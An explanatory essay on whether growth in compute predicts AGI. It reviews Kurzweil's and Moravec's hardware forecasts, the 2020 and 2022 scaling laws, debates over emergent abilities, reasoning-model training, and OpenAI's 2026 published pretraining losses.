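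Kurzweil expected the price of computing to fall at an accelerating rate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that better computers help engineers learn to build better computers, which produces exponential growth. If the money going into computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. He thought past data fitted this, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. If that trend continued, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of ten billion brains in about 2049.

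Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimated that a dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. For $1,000, that is about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 4.4 × 10¹³ on 32-bit numbers. Both are close to Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, although they are peak speeds for the chip alone, and he was counting instructions on a 1990s computer, which are a different unit.

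Kurzweil's forecast was much too high. Even on the 8-bit count, $1,000 at the end of 2025 bought less than a fiftieth of what he had expected for 2023. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations a second in about 2036. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil himself puts the current level at half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, a twentieth of his old forecast.

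Some of Kurzweil's readers think his curve held. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), adds a $270 graphics card to his graph and finds it on trend. The card performs 21.4 trillion operations a second, or about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000, while Kurzweil's published formula gives 10¹⁶ for that year. A roughly hundredfold gap is easy to overlook on a graph that covers some twenty orders of magnitude.

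The more serious problem is that the hardware Moravec predicted arrived, but a $1,000 computer still did not have a human-level mind. Kurzweil had already acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that whether we would have the software was more controversial than whether we would have the hardware.

Moravec also wrongly doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. AI companies have since spent far more than that on single training runs, because they can copy the trained model as often as they like. Moravec described this arrangement elsewhere in the same paper, with manufacturers doing the training on big computers at the factory and copying the results into huge numbers of cheaper robots.

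In 1999 Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029, and that date has held up better than his price curve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that in 2020, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 26% chance that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, in which judges interview it for hours. By October 2024 their estimate had risen to 80%. However, the date could prove right even if his calculation is unsound.

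Kurzweil's general record doesn't settle the matter, because it depends heavily on who grades it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded 108 of his own predictions from 1999 and judged 89 of them entirely correct by the end of 2009. Volunteers from the forum LessWrong graded his predictions for 2019 and found 12% true and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The blogger Dan Luu, comparing well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. These graders didn't all assess the same predictions.

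Later forecasters corrected some of these faults. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for a training run large enough to produce AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's. Her model included spending and better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. Her median estimate was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

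### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also argued from cheap computing, but without estimating the brain's computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers repeatedly did well at first by building their own expertise into a program. Then, over a period slightly longer than a typical project, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", and programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs.

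Image recognition has since provided another example. For years the best systems had a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has fewer built-in assumptions about images. It performed worse than those systems until researchers trained it on far more than a million pictures, after which it performed better.

Sutton's use of the word "inevitably" depends on Moore's law, or more exactly on a general exponential fall in the cost of computation. His argument therefore also depends on everything that kept the cost falling, including chip makers' investment and coordination. In addition, the essay only ranks methods. It gives researchers good reason to favor learning over hand-written rules, but a method can outperform the alternatives every time and still fall short of AGI.

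Sutton also does not think that language models are the best example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they are a dead end because they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the results of their own actions. He therefore rejects the conclusion of people who cite his essay to support scaling up language models.

### The 2020 scaling law

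Ten months after Sutton's essay, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a formula for how much language models improve with more computation, which Sutton had not given. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they trained many transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

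The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had for a given size, made little difference. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss fell smoothly with each of them as long as the other two were not holding it back. For compute, the trend held across more than six orders of magnitude. When the team split the compute in the best way between model size and data, they got the power law

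L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. If compute grows by a factor of k, the loss is multiplied by k^(−0.05). For k = 10 that is 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. To halve the loss, k has to be 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million.

This is close to Altman's statement that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. When the exponent is small, a power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart over a few factors of ten. For a tenfold increase, the logarithmic version predicts that loss falls by 11.5% instead of 10.9%. But Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, and their formula describes intelligence only if a given fall in loss always amounts to the same gain in intelligence, which they did not show.

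"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also says that its law must fail somewhere, since the formula lets the loss fall to zero. Its formulas for compute and for data begin to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The paper says the trend will probably have to bend by then, but warns that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

### The 2022 law and its floor

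Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

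L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Data has to grow with model size because making the model larger shrinks only the formula's second term. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, a loss of about 1.99. The limited model size adds only 0.05 to the loss, while the limited data adds 0.25, so an infinitely large model trained on the same text would only get down to 1.94.

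Hoffmann's team then built Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, so the two models took about the same compute to train. The loss formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla, the same as for an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60%. The team concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

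If developers always divide their compute in the best way, the formula reduces to one with a single input:

L(C) = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = ab/(a + b)

With the published values, κ is about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. No amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of it would be 0.97, well below the floor of 1.69. Under the 2020 law, a million times the compute would have halved the total loss.

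Both teams fitted their data well, but the first team's formula predicts that halving the loss would take a million times the compute, while the second team's predicts that it is impossible because it includes one added constant. Scaling laws reliably predict the next training run or two, but predictions far beyond the data depend heavily on which formula the researcher chose.

### Corrections to the fit

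Hoffmann's published numbers were slightly wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They noticed that Hoffmann's margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected floor is about 1.82, and the exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37. The practical advice still holds, because the corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. The old values had implied several times as many.

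In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that the formula often fits the measurements considerably worse than other methods do, and that little theory supports it. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D was more accurate. They also confirmed an earlier explanation for the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 advice. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a big one. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce either result by leaving these parameters out or counting them.

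They also warned that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The loss can seem to respond weakly to compute when much of it cannot be removed. Leaving out the floor probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.15.

### Why loss follows a power law

The usual explanation for these laws is that language itself contains power laws. A few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern known as Zipf's law. If the separate facts and skills a model has to learn follow the same kind of pattern, the model learns the common ones first. Each further one takes more effort to learn and helps less often, so the average loss falls as a power law.

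Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws depend on power laws in the training data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving along links at random. The data contained no power laws. They trained small transformers to predict the next point, and the loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data. A power-law curve fitted the measurements far better than an exponential one.

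The data side of this result is simple to explain, because learning the network just by counting which hops occur gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, which is already a power law. The researchers also trained models on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

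The experiment supports the claim about loss, because a regularity that appears in so many settings is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset or design. It gives less support to the claim about ability. A model trained on random hops can learn nothing beyond a table of probabilities, yet its loss curve is as smooth as a language model's, so a smooth curve is not a sign that a model is approaching general intelligence.

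### A law with a date and a law without one

Moore's law and the scaling law look alike on a graph, since both are straight or nearly straight lines on suitable scales. Written out, they are quite different:

Moore's law: N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Scaling law: L(C) = E + K × C^(−κ)

Moore's law has time as its only input, so a forecast requires only a date, whereas the scaling law's input is compute, which somebody has to buy. Moore's law also describes a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, while each further step down in loss takes several times as much compute as the one before.

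To get a forecast with a date from the scaling law, one has to add an assumption about how fast compute will grow. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, does this explicitly. Chien-Ping Lu treats the C in the formula as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require. How much energy this work takes depends on the chips, the number formats, the design of the model and the software. If that overall efficiency doubles g times a year while the yearly energy budget stays fixed, then after t years the fraction of the above-floor loss that remains is

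X(t) = (1 + (2^(gt) − 1) / (g × ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression in the outer brackets is the total logical compute so far, relative to the first year's. With Lu's value of κ, 0.063, and no improvement in efficiency, 86% of the loss above the floor remains after ten years. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, 75% remains. If it doubles every 16 months, a rate researchers once measured for image-recognition algorithms, 69% remains. With the κ of about 0.15 from Hoffmann's formula, 50% would remain if efficiency doubled every two years, so the forecast depends at least as much on the exponent κ as on how fast efficiency improves.

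Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency are "not optional". That is right in the long run, since budgets can't keep growing tenfold, but too strong in the short run, because developers can also buy more chips and electricity, as they have been doing. Lu also points out that AI has no agreed pace of improvement comparable to the chip industry's. Depending on the measure, efficiency doubles anywhere from less than once a year to more than four times.

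Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, include spending in their estimate. They estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year through better hardware, investment about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. Under the 2020 law, that increase would cut loss by 11% a year and halve it in about six years.

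Cheaper hardware is the smallest of the three factors. At 1.5-fold a year, it alone would take almost six years to produce the tenfold increase that all three together produce in one. Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton all relied on the falling price of computation, but on these figures it accounts for only about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the growth now comes from companies spending more and researchers improving their methods.

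### From lower loss to new abilities

So far this predicts when a model will reach a certain loss. The second of the four claims is that reaching that loss brings general ability, and the best-known argument for it is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. A model that predicts text first learns what is easy and common, such as spelling, grammar and which words go together. After that, it can improve only by getting harder cases right, which requires knowledge, logic and an idea of what the writer is thinking. Gwern therefore expected ever larger networks, trained on enough varied data, to learn to reason, because reasoning is the easiest remaining way to predict better.

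On this view, small changes in loss can hide large changes in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on following an argument correctly. A model that raises the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 99% has learned something important. Its loss at that position falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005.

If learning to reason barely changes the loss, as in this example, we can't use a forecast of the loss, however exact, to predict whether a model will learn to reason. The model could lower its loss by the same amount by memorising more place names. Gwern's argument makes it plausible that models will keep gaining abilities, but it gives no way to work out which ones or when.

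### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that abilities often do not rise as smoothly as loss falls. On dozens of tasks, including adding three-digit numbers, small models did no better than chance, and performance rose sharply past a certain size. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so forecasters could not have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

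Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so the score seems to jump even though the skill improves steadily. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps on a large collection of tasks occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

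The criticism explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because users mostly need the whole answer to be right. A program that is 95% correct may not run. The scoring also doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and compared their loss with their test results. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some of the harder tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used smoother ways of scoring.

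This supports part of the ability claim, since loss did predict test performance within one family of models. It also means that a forecaster looking only at models with loss above the threshold would have seen no progress. Performance averaged over many benchmarks is easier to predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that this average follows compute fairly closely. But an average can rise steadily while models remain unable to do some kinds of work, and AGI requires nearly all kinds.

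### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the belief that scaling is predictable is largely a misunderstanding. Scaling laws, they write, only describe how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. People care about new abilities, and no law governs when these appear. They accept that abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly with scale, but they think such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

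They also offer a reason why models might stop gaining new abilities. If language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, more text eventually stops helping because it contains no new kinds of task. They leaned towards this view in 2024, partly because models did badly on tests of learning unfamiliar skills. They added that trends end without warning. In their view, processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds stopped rising mainly because going faster was no longer worth the cost.

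Their logical point is sound, and nothing in Kaplan's or Hoffmann's work contradicts it. Their guess about training text has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues list, among results from 2026, an OpenAI proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. No training text contained that proof. The models behind such results were trained extensively by trial and reward as well as by pretraining, so the results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". But they do show that little can be inferred from this conclusion about what scaling can achieve in combination with other methods.

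### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like intelligence

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claimed to have proved that no practical amount of computation is enough to learn human-like intelligence from data.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might in new situations, somewhat more often than a program that acts at random. They show that a method that could always do this efficiently could also be used to efficiently solve a class of problems called NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that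 none exists. If they are right, the computation the engineer needs would grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that it would exceed the capacity of any data centre.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It allows the link between situations and behaviour to be any pattern, including one designed to be impossible to learn, whereas human behaviour is a particular pattern with a great deal of structure. Repairing the proof would require a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that this pattern is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for the fact that every learning system finds some patterns easier than others, and that human behaviour may be among the easier ones.

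Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about. Finding the shortest route through any given set of cities is NP-hard, but delivery companies routinely find excellent routes. The theorem's low bar is also a reason not to apply it to real human behaviour, because language models already continue human writing far better than chance. None of this proves that learning from data can reach AGI. The ability claim still depends on what trained models turn out to be able to do.

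## OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2: what more training compute bought

OpenAI's models are the best public record of how ability has changed as developers spent more on training, because the company has published the loss of 13 of them, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the models of 2026. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people expected OpenAI to follow it with a much larger, far more capable model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described in December 2024 how that expectation had faded.

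### A large model that disappointed

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was training a successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, and that it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and a delay to Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling for years, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* concluded that AI was levelling off below the ability of human experts, based on such reports and on test scores that had hardly moved since early 2023.

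The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. Understanding AI wrote that both accounts could be true, because the unreleased models were probably better than their predecessors but not by enough to justify what they cost to run. A company with a dramatically better model would have sold it even at a very high price, and OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model.

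OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers within months.

### Why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute

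Before GPT-5, each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous one. On that trend, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI did not have enough chips to continue the trend. By You's estimates, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute was used to answer users, so the run would have taken most of the rest and left little for the experiments researchers need to work out how to train the next model. A hundredfold increase every two years also requires capacity to grow tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic. Even a hundredfold increase every three years would require almost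 fivefold annual growth.

OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and that scaling it would resume once the easy gains from reasoning models ran out. On this account, which Transformer also gives, GPT-5 is weak evidence about whether larger pretraining runs work, because OpenAI chose not to attempt one. GPT-5 is better evidence about the growth claim, because limited chip supply held back the trend in pretraining before anyone had shown that the scaling law had failed.

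### How reasoning models turn compute into ability

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, about two operations per parameter. If it has to answer a hard problem in a single token, it can use only that much. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of working, it can use about 10,000 times as much, and each step can build on the results of earlier ones. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. GPT-4 already got some benefit from it, which encouraged OpenAI to train models specifically to use it, starting with o1 in September 2024.

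OpenAI has not published its exact method, but the general approach is well known. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to do things that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or going back after a mistake.

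If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt scores exactly average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and the number of those depends a good deal on its pretraining. Reward training and pretraining are partly substitutes, because a developer can spend the next dollar on either, but better pretraining also gives the model more problems to learn from during reward training.

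Figures from late 2026 show how much OpenAI's models gained this way. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives these numbers:

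| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on both measures, scoring about 10 points higher on the index, so the larger training run did improve ability. But o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o with no change in loss, and o3 gained 22 with almost no change. GPT-4.5 disappointed largely because a cheaper method had already produced a bigger improvement. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed practically the same.

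Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing fits only roughly, because o1 came out five months after April 2024. Reasoning models are still the most obvious explanation for why ability grew faster while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed.

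### What the extra thinking costs

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that these gains can continue at a reasonable price. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Reward training had to increase about ten-thousandfold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in thinking time.

Ord's explanation is that reward training gives the model very little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reward training it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

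The early gains were cheap because companies started with very little reward training. If it makes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. If it makes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. By autumn 2025, according to Transformer, post-training was starting to cost about as much as pretraining, and Epoch AI's researchers thought the growth in post-training could not last much more than another year. Thinking time adds to the cost of every answer, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

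Ord's comparison describes well what happens when a developer pushes one method further and changes nothing else. It doesn't show that ability has to become more expensive, because developers can also improve the underlying model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On another test, of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, it gained 6.2 points while writing 22% fewer tokens, so longer thinking cannot explain that gain.

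### The loss record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in November 2026 in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to propose that companies agree on common limits based on these losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is on average the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

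GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, its long-running tests on open mathematics problems suddenly began to produce major results. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, where the perplexity would be about 2.

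He also writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that it wasn't clear in advance that models would master mathematics at 0.76. This makes the forecast hard to test, because almost any impressive new ability would confirm it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts Pachocki's account of events but questions what caused them. Loss, reward training, tools and thinking time all improved over the same years, so a breakthrough at a loss of 0.76 doesn't show that the lower loss produced it. To find out, researchers would have to give a model of GPT-4o's quality the same reward training and thinking time as the 2026 models and see how many of the problems it solved. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

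Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

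At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. It also has an unreleased model at 0.732. From there, it would reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities in two to four months at the newer rate, or one and a half to two and a half years at the older one. The forecast depends mostly on whether the newer rate lasts, and there is less than a year of data on that rate.

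### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements together, on a large stock of chips that it had not yet used for pretraining. If gw is right, much of the fall in 2026 was progress that would otherwise have arrived in 2024 and 2025, and the pace should slow once the backlog is gone.

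This explanation fits the dates well, and OpenAI's own account partly agrees with it. But a backlog at OpenAI can't fully explain the industry's speed-up, because Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. 机器之心 reports that it was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Anthropic uses different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Both curves are fairly flat and then steep, possibly because both companies were waiting for new data centres.

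Anthropic's figures also make it less clear how much of the fall came from compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5's pretraining alone would have taken if it had followed the old trend. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reward training. Much of the money spent on compute therefore pays for finding better methods, which then make each training run cheaper.

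OpenAI's graph does not test a scaling law directly, because it plots loss against release dates and the company has not said how much compute each model used. The steep fall is consistent with the loss claim, and so are the flat years if OpenAI added little effective compute to pretraining in that time. To test the claim, outsiders would need the compute figures and the losses that OpenAI's researchers predicted before each run.

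### What the number leaves out

The test data come from OpenAI's internal code. The company relies on this measurement more than any other to judge its pretraining, but code is only one kind of text. If a developer trained its newer models on more code, this loss would fall faster than the loss on novels or legal contracts. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor measure of their general ability.

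The test set is also small. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also not be comparable, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model has not changed. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 under the old method, and GPT-4o may have improved on GPT-4 even though the graph doesn't show it. GPT-4.5 is hard to judge for the same reason. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, a common guess, the 2020 formula would predict a loss of about 0.81, but its actual loss was 0.876. Part of that gap could come from the different tokens,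 and the formula's exponent comes from web text, so it may not hold for code. The token change in GPT-4o can't explain the steep fall in loss two years later.

Companies could avoid this difficulty by reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token, as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the score of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

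Nobody knows the floor for this loss either, and the graph's meaning depends heavily on it. Suppose the loss above the floor shrinks with compute at the rate in Hoffmann's 2022 formula. The fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is then equivalent to about three times the effective compute if the floor is zero, and about seventy times if it is 0.6.

Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, with each small reduction corresponding to a larger increase in intelligence. He may well be right, but he could then read either a fast or a slow fall as rapid progress. Only an independent measure of ability can show whether progress is rapid.

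Loss doesn't match measured capability very well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, as the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show. In the other direction, METR found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as progress on the loss did.

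In December 2026, METR's researchers suggested a possible reason for the gap between perplexity and measured ability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that only the ability indices reflect this. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Whatever the explanation, the ability claim holds only loosely for these models. Lower loss has gone with greater ability over the whole period, but a given fall in loss has accompanied very different gains in measured ability at different times.

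### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Several prominent researchers believe that language models will not reach AGI however much developers scale them. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before almost all the evidence in OpenAI's 2026 losses was available, and "current approaches" have changed since then.

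Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research "just with big computers". His 2024 remark about a plateau has held up poorly as a claim about what pretraining could still deliver, because the loss has fallen so far since. His later view has held up better, as OpenAI and Anthropic both credit research with much of their recent progress. But most of that research went into training language models better, and Sutskever expected researchers to need something more fundamental.

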